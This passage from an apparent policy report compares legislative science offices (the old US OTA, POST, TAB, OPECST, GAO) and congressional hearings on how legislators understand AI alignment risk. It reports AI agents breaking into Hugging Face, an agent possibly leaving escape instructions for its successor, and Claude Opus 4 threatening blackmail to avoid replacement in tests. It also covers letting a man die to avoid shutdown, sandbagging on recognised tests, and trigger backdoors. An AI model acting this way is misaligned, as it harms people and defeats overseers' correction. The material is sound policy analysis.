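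According to Goldman, the office closed because too few members had ever used it. This explanation fits the other evidence best. Slowness and one-sided requests both reduced the number of members who would miss the office, and members who had never been allowed to request its work were unlikely to fight for it. Granger Morgan, a former staff member, wrote at the time that the office was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to downsize, though he also believes that its work on missile defence had made it a target.

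### How the design would suit frontier AI

If a committee chair had requested a full assessment on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, the office, at its usual pace, would have published the report between January and July 2028. The models it covered would by then be several generations old.

A slow study could still be worth having, because some of what legislators need to know changes slowly. Developers still train models rather than write them by hand, training still rewards only what the scorer measures, and a test that finds no problems still proves little. A report that explained these points carefully would stay useful much longer than one that ranked the current models. Short notes could then cover each new incident and refer back to the report.

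The office's habit of giving options without a recommendation also suits AI, because experts disagree about the size of the risk. The same report could serve a member who fears loss of control and one who thinks it unlikely. Richard Sclove, who studied the office for the Wilson Center, a think tank, objects that such reports look more neutral than they are, because someone has to decide what to study and which effects count. For example, a panel that listed loss of control under "malfunctions" would influence its readers before presenting any options.

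Advisory panels would be harder to fill fairly for frontier AI than for acid rain, where an office could find plenty of scientists who did not work for a power company. The people who know most about how a frontier model was trained work for the company that trained it, and much of the evidence is on that company's computers. A panel can include them, but it also needs someone else who can tell when they leave something out.

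Under the 1972 act, executive agencies must give the office information when it asks, which would presumably cover the government's own tests of AI models. The office's board can also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack were limited to dates that OpenAI chose. A revived board could demand records from other dates if at least one member voted with the other party. The act forbids the office to run laboratories or test facilities, so it would have to rely on government testers or hire outside ones to test a model.

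The rule on who may request a study is the worst fit for AI. In 1983 a few committees could reasonably claim jurisdiction over lie detectors. AI now comes up in bills on defence, schools, banking and health, and a member who first encounters it in one of these bills would have to persuade a committee chair to request a study, then wait two years for it. The office would also need to answer small questions, such as what members can and cannot conclude from a reported incident.

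### Attempts to bring it back

Because the 1972 act is still in force, Congress could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. It did something similar for the Administrative Conference, a small body that advises on how agencies work, which it also defunded in 1995 and then revived in 2009 with $1.5 million.

Representative Mark Takano has repeatedly tried to restore the office's funding. In 2016 he proposed $2.5 million, and the House voted it down 223 to 179. Similar amendments failed in 2017 and 2018. In 2019, after Democrats regained control of the House, its Appropriations Committee put $6 million for the office into the bill that funds Congress, less than a fifth of the office's 1995 budget after adjusting for inflation. The final act, signed that December, included no money for the office.

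Congress had meanwhile commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government is run. In its October 2019 report, the academy concluded that Congress had trouble both getting advice and absorbing it. Committees had 38 per cent fewer staff in 2015 than in 1981, and congressional hearings had fallen by 63 per cent over a similar period. The academy recommended strengthening the existing agencies and creating the post of congressional science and technology adviser, who would help committees hire experts and watch for coming issues.

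The academy's report did not evaluate reopening the old office, although Congress had funded the study partly to learn whether a separate body was needed. When a member asked why at a House Science Committee hearing that December, Michael McCord, who had served on the academy's panel, said that reopening it would not be a terrible idea, but that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that". He doubted that members would sustain it. This is a reasonable political forecast, but it did not tell Congress whether a separate body was needed.

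In September 2019 Takano had also introduced a bill to rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology and fix some of its faults. The bill would have let any member request a study, and let staff brief members and help draft bills without waiting for the board. It had 51 cosponsors, one of them a Republican, and Republican Thom Tillis introduced a near-identical version in the Senate. The House bill never got out of committee, and support then fell. Duffany counts 31 cosponsors for the next version and 11 for the one after that. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), a bill-tracking page, lists only Democrats as sponsors of the 2023 version, which also stalled in committee.

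On 2 May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked the appropriators for $6 million to restore the Office of Technology Assessment in the 2026 financial year, the same amount as in 2019. No Republican signed the request, and the office has not reopened.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology revived the academy's idea of an adviser in a draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*. Congress set up the commission to study biotechnology, but the draft covers all of science and technology. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from the Government Accountability Office's science team. Any member could ask for an explanation or an assessment. The adviser would also help committees recruit specialists, lend them staff and keep a database of science fellows.

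This would probably be faster than the old office and open to many more people. It would also have less protection, because there is no balanced board and the two people who appoint the adviser normally both belong to the majority party in their chamber. Either chamber could dismiss the adviser by its own resolution, so an adviser who published something as unwelcome as the missile defence paper might not last long. The draft does not require the office to publish anything, but it does require monthly briefings with contributions from "leaders in technology industries", which is close to what Senator Bartlett complained about in 1963.

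The draft also contains a cross-reference error, as the clause that should set a 90-day deadline for appointing the first adviser refers to the paragraph on removal. In July 2026 the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) listed the bill as available for introduction in both chambers, meaning it still needed sponsors. A companion draft, described in the *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026), would give the Government Accountability Office's science team a permanent basis in law.

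Calls to restore the office increased that autumn. In September Moran pointed out that six of the largest technology companies employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress. In October Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, argued that AI might be the reason to revive the office. Tudor had co-written a 2019 article that supported bringing it back only with changes, because it had served too narrow a group in Congress.

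On 29 October Takano introduced a new bill with the Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and the Republican Jay Obernolte, co-author of the draft federal framework for frontier models. The new Congressional Office of Technology would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes a fast track for urgent questions alongside longer assessments.

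A two-week limit addresses the most justified complaint about the old office, but the answers would not always be good. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure in July, an analyst would have had little evidence beyond what the companies involved had published. The bill would also let the office borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research groups and industry for up to a year. This is a sensible way to recruit people who know the current models, but a year is too short to complete an old-style assessment, and someone on leave from an AI company would find it awkward to assess their employer.

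Casten argued for the bill by describing the limits of his own knowledge. In the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), he said he is confident about energy technology but cannot claim the same expertise on cybersecurity. Legislators who recognize such limits in themselves are already the most likely to use the office. Foster is a physicist, and Beyer has been studying machine learning. But the office would depend on the votes, and later the requests, of colleagues who haven't noticed that they need it.

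As of early November, the bill had not advanced past introduction, and it did not specify any funding. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

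## Parliamentary science offices at work today

Several other legislatures have an office like the one Takano's bill would restore. Britain has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), Germany has the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB), and France has OPECST, which legislators run themselves. The European Parliament has STOA, a panel of members that commissions studies. All four opened while Congress still had its own office. They exchange publications through a European network, EPTA.

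Congress relies on two agencies that each do part of a science office's work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has had a separate science and technology team since 2019. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members and their staff.

| Office | Who chooses the subjects | Who writes | Who checks the draft | Usual time | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
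| POST | Its staff, advised by a board of members and scientists | Mostly doctoral students, with staff supervisors | Parliamentary researchers, outside reviewers, the head of POST | Three to six months | Select committees |
| TAB | A Bundestag committee | The office's researchers, with outside experts | The office, then the committee | Ten weeks at the quickest, often more than a year | The committee, then other members |
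| OPECST | Leaders or committees of either chamber, sometimes OPECST itself | Legislators, with staff | All its members, by vote | Weeks after a hearing, more than a year for a large report | Its own members and the committee that asked |
| STOA | A panel of members | Mostly outside researchers on contract | Parliamentary staff | Months to more than a year | Members and committees |
| GAO science team | Mostly committees, sometimes a law | GAO analysts | GAO reviewers, outside experts, the agencies concerned | Months for a short note, a year or more for a full assessment | The committees that asked |
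| Congressional Research Service | Any member or committee, by asking | Staff specialists | Senior staff | Hours to weeks for an answer | Members' offices |

### How POST writes a briefing

POST has 13 permanent staff, eight of them on research, and can produce about 30 major briefings a year, according to its head, Oliver Bennett, in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026). Members, their staff and committee teams can suggest subjects. POST's staff rank the suggestions by how much they would help members, how timely they are, whether POST's method would add anything and whether the parliamentary libraries have already covered them. They then take a shortlist to the board, which meets about once a quarter.

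After the board has discussed a project, POST invites contributions from the public and from every university in the country, usually for six to eight weeks. A doctoral student, paid by a research funder to spend 13 weeks in parliament, then does much of the research and drafting. The student spends the first five weeks reading and conducting no more than 15 interviews. The student and a supervisor finish a draft by week eight, and two parliamentary researchers check it for impartiality and clarity. By week ten it goes to outside reviewers, who include the board, named contributors and the government department or regulator concerned, and who have ten working days to review it. In week 13 the head of POST and a professional editor read the final version.

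The main text can be at most 3,600 words. A summary of 300 to 600 words has to make sense on its own, because many members will read only that. POST describes the main points of view but makes no recommendations. Its guidance also suggests a heading on the quality of the evidence, so a student who follows it closely would cover two of the six accuracy tests, the ones on evidence and uncertainty.

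Bennett says this method lets POST take on any subject, because the office doesn't need deep technical expertise of its own. The method works better for a subject like small-scale solar power, where plenty of independent researchers can correct a mistake, than for frontier AI, where a few companies hold much of the best information. A student could interview OpenAI and the government's AI Security Institute, but might not notice if either left something out. The review stage reduces this problem, because both companies and their critics can see the draft. POST also gets some help from a university AI researcher who works in parliament three days a week.

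### Legislators as authors in France

OPECST has 18 members from each chamber. Two or three of them act as rapporteurs for a study, questioning the experts, presenting the findings and signing the report. The people who learn most are therefore legislators who will later vote on the subject. At POST, the person who learns most is a student fellow who leaves after 13 weeks, although some former fellows return to work in parliament.

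OPECST's members also vote on whether to publish. In April 2026 two rapporteurs from opposed parties presented a note on acetamiprid, an insecticide that France bans and the European Union allows. They had agreed on four recommendations, and a press conference was due that afternoon, but one rapporteur, Emeric Salmon, now wanted more hearings. OPECST's president, Stéphane Piednoir, objected that the four-page text gave no figures for the doses found in soil and water, and that nobody had heard from the European food safety agency, whose opinions the note cited. The other rapporteur, Michaël Weber, replied that the figures were in the endnotes and hinted that colleagues were stalling ahead of a farm bill. The vote was six to six, so the note failed, according to the Assemblée nationale's minutes.

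Some of Piednoir's objections were scientifically sound, and he promised that OPECST would publish an improved note. Still, the vote let six politicians block a paper on a live political dispute. Politicians on POST's board can comment on a draft, but the head of the office does the final review. The director of the old American office was in a similar position when he refused to withdraw the paper on missile defence. An OPECST report on AI that angered half the members present would be at greater risk of being blocked than one from either of those offices.

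### How quickly the offices can respond

TAB was probably the fastest of these offices on AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 10 February 2023, the Bundestag's committee on education, research and technology assessment asked for a study, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*. The resulting study, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023), is dated 21 April, ten weeks after the request and less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Five days later the committee discussed it with invited experts in a public session, which was to be broadcast on parliamentary television, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024).

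TAB could do this because it is a permanent office. Technology assessors had already followed the research behind ChatGPT for some time, so TAB didn't need to start by finding someone who understood it. It also set itself the manageable task of working out which questions politicians and the public should ask.

The study was produced quickly but has become dated. Its English abstract, Steffen Albrecht's *ChatGPT and other computational models of language processing*, describes ChatGPT as a chatbot that is based on a trained model and can write essays or computer programs. The point about training is still essential, but no chatbot study written in early 2023 could have prepared members for agents that spend days attacking another company's computers.

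POST would take longer. If, on 21 July 2026, a member had suggested a briefing on the Hugging Face incident and the board had approved it, the call for contributions would have run into September and the 13 weeks of work would have ended in the first half of December. Waiting for the next board meeting could have added up to three months. That is slow for a topic in the news, but still more than a year faster than a full assessment by the old American office.

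POST also publishes shorter notes called Rapid Responses, and says it issued one on AI and cyber resilience on 8 June 2026. It is developing a standard way to write brief evidence reviews with outside experts, together with the House of Commons Library. Its staff are trying out AI tools to go through interview notes and shorten long briefings. The tools would save time, but someone would have to check that the summary of an experiment still included the conditions of the experiment.

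A British member with one urgent question would usually go to the Library. POST also answers questions in confidence, but mostly about its own recent publications. American members have an easier time because any of them can put a question to the Congressional Research Service. The service keeps its answers to individual offices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether an answer was right or whether the member understood it.

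### What France's 2024 report said about alignment risk

OPECST has published the most detailed treatment of the subject of any of these offices. In July 2023 its members publicly discussed four scientific controversies, including whether AI is a threat (*Quatre controverses scientifiques d’actualité*, 2023). The leadership of both chambers then jointly requested a full study, which OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024) describes as a rare procedure. The rapporteurs delivered the study in November 2024.

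The first 120 or so pages of the main text of *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) cover the technology and its market. They explain neural networks, how training adjusts them, how developers refine a general model for particular uses, and why the result is a "black box". A legislator who read this part would easily pass the test on trained and partly opaque behaviour. The explanation should also last, since it covers methods rather than one year's products.

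About a dozen pages then deal with AGI, existential risk and the "singularity", the point at which AI would overtake people. Sabatou and colleagues separate alignment risk from misuse clearly enough, giving malicious uses their own section. They say that AI systems could cause catastrophes regardless of their developers' intentions if they began to behave in ways that endanger human life. They quote a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who warn that a superintelligent system might itself cause harm, without a person misusing it.

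But the rapporteurs never connect this warning to their account of training. Their survey of opinions on existential risk does not explain how rewarding a model for a high score could give it an aim that nobody intended. Without that explanation, a reader has little reason to think the danger is more than science fiction.

Sabatou and colleagues also describe a test by Anthropic in which the company's model Claude 3 wrote, unprompted, that it was probably being tested. They report the circumstances correctly, but treat the remark as a possible sign that the model could reflect on its own thinking and list it among the milestones on the way to AGI. The remark was more useful to legislators as an example of the limits of testing and a reason to be careful with test results.

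They overstated one piece of evidence. They said that a new version of GPT-4 had reached the level of a mathematical researcher. They based this on a remark by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who helped create a test called MATH and said the model's results on it showed it was basically as good at maths as he was. MATH consists of hard problems from school competitions, not research problems.

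The rapporteurs' treatment of uncertainty is mixed. They set out three camps and spoke to people from each. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told them that the current type of model would not bring AGI much closer. Yoshua Bengio described himself as agnostic about AGI and proposed precautions. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, feared that AI would probably cause his death. The survey of opinions records this fear but not his reasons.

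Sabatou and colleagues conclude that AGI is possible but uncertain, that the singularity is less likely than AGI, and that existential risk is less likely still. This order is correct if each step requires the one before, but it doesn't show how small the existential risk is. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving, leads to a singularity in half of those cases, and the singularity ends in catastrophe one time in ten. Catastrophe is then the least likely of the three, but a 3 per cent chance of it would still be an enormous risk. The order also rests on the mistaken assumption that serious trouble requires a singularity, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without one.

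The weakest part concerns the people who want to halt AI research. The rapporteurs call them "techno-pessimists" and give them more space than the other two camps together, but devote much of it to transhumanism, a movement to enhance human beings with technology. The rapporteurs argue that Elon Musk and others frighten people about AI to sell remedies such as implants that connect brains to computers. They conclude that most techno-pessimism rests on transhumanist beliefs and has no scientific basis.

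Sabatou and colleagues may be right about Musk's motives. But the petition for a pause that they discuss had 33,707 signatures by 2024, and the signatories cannot all have had a commercial interest in brain implants. They list Bengio as a signatory, but four pages later they put him in the moderate camp, whose position they consider better grounded in science. Even if every signatory had a bad motive, a legislator would still need to know whether training an AI can give it unintended aims.

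The rapporteurs also accuse the pessimists of treating AI as if it were human. Some people do imagine a machine that hates us, but alignment risk does not require one. For example, an agent can cheat because cheating has earned it high scores, without having any feelings about people.

The remedy in this part of the report is to "demystify" AI, which OPECST first recommended in 2017. Better public knowledge would be useful, but it would not change how companies train or test their models. OPECST's *ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), the short summary that most members were more likely to read, begins by saying that AI feeds both irrational anxieties and excessive expectations.

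### What members took from a hearing in 2026

OPECST returned to the subject on 2 April 2026, when two of the three rapporteurs, Alexandre Sabatou and Corinne Narassiguin, led a hearing to update the report. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computer science institute, said that in a year AI had gone from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher. The report had already credited GPT-4 with a researcher's level in 2024. Gerbeau also said that AI agents raised questions about loss of control, and that how to evaluate models' safety was still very much an open question.

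Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety that also campaigns for regulation, told members something the 2024 report had left out, which is that advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly if they judge that a high score would reduce their chances of being deployed. He added that researchers had begun to observe this behaviour, at least under experimental conditions (OPECST, *Où va l'IA*, 2026). In these brief remarks, he also distinguished this risk from the misuse of AI for biological and computer attacks.

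Nobody asked him about it. Narassiguin said that existential risks were still very present but that attention had moved to shorter-term ones. She then asked the panel about France's dependence on foreign technology. Later questions were about employees who use AI without permission, and about the environment.

At the end, Piednoir recalled a video about a paperclip factory, which he said had made a strong impression on members. They had discussed it when the rapporteurs presented their report in 2024. The story comes from a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system's only goal is to make paperclips, and it pursues that goal at humanity's expense. Raja Chatila, a professor who sits on OPECST's scientific council, said the video showed what a stupid AI could produce. Piednoir agreed and called it a caricature.

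The system in the paperclip story is extremely good at making paperclips, and the disaster happens because it has the wrong aim, so the story is a caricature, but not of stupidity. Chatila's remark reflects the same mistake that a reader of the International AI Safety Report could make on seeing loss of control listed under "malfunctions". Members still remembered the story after 16 months, but their president, at least, had forgotten its point.

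On 30 April Sabatou and Narassiguin presented their conclusions. They made seven recommendations:

1. support research and connect companies with AI start-ups;
2. fund a variety of approaches, since nobody can predict the next advance;
3. develop "frugal" AI that needs less data and computing;
4. measure AI's energy use and its effect on the climate better;
5. train employees and students;
6. stop the hidden use of AI at work;
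7. enforce French and European law strictly.

The dangers they described were leaks of company data, disinformation and cyberattacks, which are misuse or ordinary accidents. They did not mention loss of control or models that recognise when they are being tested. The seventh recommendation could cover both indirectly, because Grimonpont had told members that European law treats such behaviour as a systemic risk, but a reader of the conclusions would not learn that the law covers it. Members then discussed data centres, teaching and autonomous weapons, and adopted the conclusions unanimously.

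The minutes do not show why the point disappeared. Sabatou and Narassiguin may have doubted it, or thought it outside the scope of a hearing whose title was about innovations and uses. They had received accurate information, but their written conclusions four weeks later did not include it.

Narassiguin told her colleagues that parts of the report were already obsolete, less than two years after it appeared, and that such changes were hard for politicians to anticipate. Sabatou noted that the report had named AI agents as something to watch, which was a good forecast to make in November 2024.

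### What the other offices cover

POST has written a good deal about AI, mostly about its everyday effects. The abstract of *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)* names risks "relating to privacy, intellectual property and disinformation" as examples, though an abstract of three sentences has to leave a lot out. In October 2024 POST published short items on AI regulation and on technology in the workforce, and in December 2025 it published *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, a briefing on jobs and working conditions.

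These are reasonable subjects that members ask about, but an office that follows its members' interests will tend to miss subjects they haven't heard of. POST tries to correct for this by looking ahead. In 2024 it consulted hundreds of experts on what parliament might face over the next five years. A board that includes scientists can also propose subjects that politicians are unlikely to think of.

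A brief for the Austrian parliament by the technology assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW-ITA, 2023, updated November 2024) is more dismissive. It mentions fantasies of machines that are hostile to people, and says that research is still a long way from such developments. This is a fair description of films, but it fails the first test as a description of alignment risk, because an AI system can pursue the wrong aim without hostility. ÖAW-ITA wrote the brief with colleagues from the German institute that runs TAB. Such cooperation lets small parliaments share scarce expertise, but it can also spread a misunderstanding from one country to another.

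### Who uses the work

POST counts citations of its work. Between January and July 2025, 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings cited its research, according to Bennett. In the first half of the year, its website had more than 190,000 views, 112 publications outside parliament cited its briefings, and it helped members and parliamentary staff reach outside experts more than 200 times.

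Bennett points out that the figure of 54 understates use. It counts a debate once even if several members cite POST, as three did in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. It also leaves out private meetings and members who use a briefing without saying so. But some of the 54 are library briefings, where a citation shows that another researcher read POST's work, not that a legislator did. Bennett gives no separate count for AI and no comparison with earlier years.

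Citations are also weak evidence of understanding. In a 2023 review of research on legislatures, summarised by Bennett, Mathieu Ouimet and colleagues found that legislators use evidence to make decisions, to think about a problem, or to strengthen a position for strategic reasons. Thinking about a problem is the use that matters most for alignment risk, and it probably produces the fewest citations. According to Bennett, committees mainly take facts and figures from POST to support their own conclusions, but they also use its briefings to define terms, explain difficult ideas and choose subjects for inquiries.

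POST's *Editorial policy* says the office primarily supports select committees. This is probably sensible, because a committee's staff can absorb a briefing and turn it into questions for a minister. The government also has to reply to a committee's report, so a department may have to answer a point that POST explained well. But members who do not sit on the relevant committee may never see the briefing.

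Testing whether a briefing improves understanding would require asking members the same questions before they read it, soon afterwards and a year later. Bennett reports no such test. TAB's study reached a committee in time for discussion at a public session in April 2023, but the session doesn't show what members remembered. OPECST's minutes are more revealing than any of these figures because its members discuss the evidence on the record and return to it later.

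### Whose budget pays for it

POST gets a large share of its labour from doctoral students whose funders pay for them. About 30 students a year work there for 13 weeks each, equivalent to seven and a half full-time people, nearly as many as its eight permanent research staff. This is good value for parliament, but a cut in research funding could reduce the number of briefings even if no politician wanted that.

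The science team at GAO, the American auditor, faces a different danger because it shares a budget with people who investigate the government. In May 2025 GAO found that the Trump administration had broken the law by withholding money that Congress had approved for electric vehicle chargers. The next month, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's budget by 49 per cent, from about $812 million to about $415 million. The science team, one of more than a dozen at GAO, had no part in the finding, but it could hardly have escaped a cut of that size.

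In 1995 Representative Packard told the House that it could close the Office of Technology Assessment partly because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could do the same work. In 2025 House appropriators proposed halving GAO's budget without creating anything to replace its science team. The Senate's version kept GAO's funding level, and so did the law Congress passed in November 2025, which provided about $812 million.

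## Hearings and committee inquiries

Committees use the work of science offices, but they also collect evidence themselves by questioning witnesses in public. Outsiders can then watch legislators ask questions and react to the answers, which citation counts don't measure.

### How a congressional hearing works

In the US Congress, the committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses a hearing's subject and title and picks most of the witnesses. The minority can usually invite one. Witnesses send in written testimony beforehand, and staff use it to prepare questions. At the hearing, each witness speaks for about five minutes. Members then take turns, and each has five minutes for both questions and answers.

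The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a typical hearing on AI on 25 June 2025. It lasted 100 minutes and had three witnesses. Fourteen members asked about chips, energy, jobs, propaganda, state laws and data centres, as well as AI that escapes human control. Seth Moulton asked which norms an international agreement on AI should contain. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, began to explain why any agreement was a long way off, but Moulton stopped him because time was short.

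Members who run out of time can ask for a written answer, which the committee adds to the record later. The hearing itself produces no findings. Nobody has to decide which witness was right, and the government doesn't have to respond.

Members of the minority have little say over who appears. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath after the Hugging Face incident, but that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. The Democrats sent OpenAI written questions instead, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. This is a precise question about alignment risk, but a letter gives members no chance to follow up on an evasive reply.

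### How a British inquiry differs

A select committee inquiry in the British parliament usually takes months. The committee publishes a call for written evidence, which anyone can answer, and then questions witnesses over several sessions. Members can question one witness for longer than five minutes. The committee then agrees on a report. By convention the government replies in writing within about two months, and ministers can reject every recommendation as long as they say so in the reply.

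The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used this procedure to study large language models. It opened its inquiry in July 2023, heard 41 witnesses, received more than 900 pages of written evidence and reported in February 2024. The committee judged that AI would almost certainly not threaten humanity's existence within three years, and very probably not within ten. It also thought the government had become too preoccupied with a narrow idea of AI safety.

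Some experts would call the committee's forecast complacent, but the committee stated its uncertainty well by giving rough probabilities and dates. The first period ends in February 2027, when anyone can check the forecast. The House China committee never had to produce such a joint judgement, so its members could leave with 14 different ideas of what they had heard.

The British procedure has drawbacks too. The technology can change during an inquiry, as it did when Google launched its Gemini models while the Lords committee was still at work. A summary can also omit a point that a witness explained well. In France, OPECST's conclusions left out what Arthur Grimonpont had told members about models that recognise when they are being tested.

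### Who explained AI to the Senate

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings in 2023 and 2024, all titled "Oversight of AI", that gave many senators their first extended look at the subject. The hearings covered rules, principles, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped short passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes.

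The paper's witness counts are inconsistent. Leach says in one place that 21 people testified, and in another that ten of 16 witnesses came from industry. Her appendix lists 21 and labels eight of them only as technology industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three more have both an industry label and another label, including Yoshua Bengio, whom most people would call an academic.

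Industry therefore supplied 38 per cent of the witnesses on a narrow count and 52 per cent on a broad one. The share reaches 62 per cent only if we add Helen Toner and William Saunders, whom Leach lists as formerly in the industry. Both had left OpenAI and were not there to represent the industry. Companies were the largest group, but Leach's claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry is too strong.

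She found that senators repeated three ideas from industry witnesses: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values. She also found that the senators often dropped the witnesses' caveats. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI tools might one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses".

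This example is believable, but Leach does not count how often senators dropped or kept caveats. Her other example is weaker because Senator Dick Durbin kept the caveat when he spoke of AI's "positive potential" and said that drug companies "could" use it to find new treatments. No second person checked her coding.

She also reads too much into Blumenthal's remark that he did not expect a pause in AI development. He was complaining about missing rules when he compared the situation to a gold rush with too few law enforcers. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers of the most powerful models, so he evidently did not think regulation was pointless.

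Leach, a critic of the industry, regards AGI itself as hype. She says that models copy rather than learn, and that the technology will never live up to its promises. On this view, a senator who worries about superintelligence has already accepted the industry's story, so her study can't show whether senators understood alignment risk. Her view of the technology has also held up poorly. In *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao* (2026), the mathematician told a House subcommittee that AI agents had solved many long-standing open problems in his field. But senators can lose a witness's caveats whether or not the witness turns out to be right.

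### Four exchanges in June 2025

The China committee's hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", so most members came to talk about competition. The other two witnesses were Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

In his opening statement, Clark distinguished misuse of AI from AI systems doing things their creators did not intend. He illustrated the second with an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions of the experiment, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that this was an extreme experimental situation, that other companies' models had behaved similarly in tests, and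 that nobody was yet seeing this behavior in the real world.

Everyone in the room had therefore heard a sound account of alignment risk before the questions began. Four members tried to discuss the subject, with mixed results.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had spoken before Clark. He showed a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which the last humans fight an AI army that has escaped their control, and said this was a form of AGI. He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". Within a few sentences, he had moved from AI that nobody controls to what sounded like a tool of the Chinese government.

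He also announced his AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He wanted companies to hold back AI systems until "we know it is safe". No current test can establish that, and harm can occur before release, as when OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face during testing. The witnesses could have pointed out the lack of such a test, but nobody asked them about the bill.

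Krishnamoorthi later asked Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI system called Alex could let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced. Clark answered that Anthropic tests its models in extreme situations and that the models "sometimes" take such actions. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes", and Clark agreed. Krishnamoorthi had correctly called it an experiment, but his summary of Clark's answer left out "sometimes".

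Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about the blackmail. The transcript shows that he made clear it happened in a test ("in this experiment, and I emphasized it was an experiment"), though he was less sure which company's model it was. He then asked Clark whether he should be worried and, if not, why not.

Clark said that he shouldn't be, because AI companies do this safety research and publish it. This was a poor answer, because publication makes Dunn more likely to hear about a dangerous tendency but does not remove the tendency. Clark then turned to Chinese models, whose developers might not reveal such behaviour.

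Dunn then asked whether a model could act one way for six months and then another way. The question concerns the limits of testing, though he added that he meant Chinese AI. Clark confirmed that Anthropic had shown how someone could plant a hidden behaviour that a certain word or phrase would trigger. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to look for such a behaviour in a model.

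The estimate was useful to a legislator who might vote on testing rules, though Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better. But Clark's example was one of misuse, since a planted behaviour requires a person with bad intentions. He did not mention that a model might also learn from training to behave well only when there are signs that it is being watched.

**Nathaniel Moran**, also a Republican, explained the technology better than any other member. He said that programmers used to write each rule for a system to follow, but now "the system itself effectively writes the rules". He understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways that people cannot control. He then asked how the United States could make use of this while keeping the same capability from China.

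Clark replied that nobody would want an AI system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor. This was a much clearer reason for concern than anything he had told Dunn. Beall told Moran that AI systems are "grown" and that "There is no science here. It is alchemy". "Grown" is a fair simplification, but "no science" is an exaggeration, because researchers can run controlled experiments on models and partly interpret them.

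Moran also asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall said it was an AI system able to build its own successors, which would be dangerous in any country. Moran said he absolutely agreed, recalled how America had become a superpower, and concluded, "We have to win this race." He accepted Beall's red line but not its implication that a country could win the race and still lose control of its AI.

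**Jill Tokuda**, a Democrat, saw this consequence. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that everyone would have to deal with. No other member distinguished the danger of AI from the danger of its owner so clearly. She was less careful when she grouped loss of control with invented facts and bias in current models, which have different causes and can be fairly harmless.

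By then her five minutes were over, so she asked for written answers, and her colleagues heard no reply to the most useful question about alignment risk. The transcript has a placeholder for the written answers but does not include them.

| Test | Krishnamoorthi | Dunn | Moran | Tokuda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates misuse from alignment risk | No, runs them together | Partly, then turns to Chinese AI | Partly, then turns to the race | Yes |
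| Knows behaviour is trained and partly opaque | Not addressed | Not addressed | Trained, yes; opaque, only hinted at | Mentions unpredictability, not its cause |
| Knows the limits of evaluations | No, expects proof of safety | Yes, by implication | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Gives evidence with its conditions | Partly: "experiment", but not "sometimes" | Yes | No evidence given | Cites testimony only |
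| States uncertainty and disagreement | No | Asks whether to worry | Calls it his understanding | Asks open questions, but mentions no dissenting experts |
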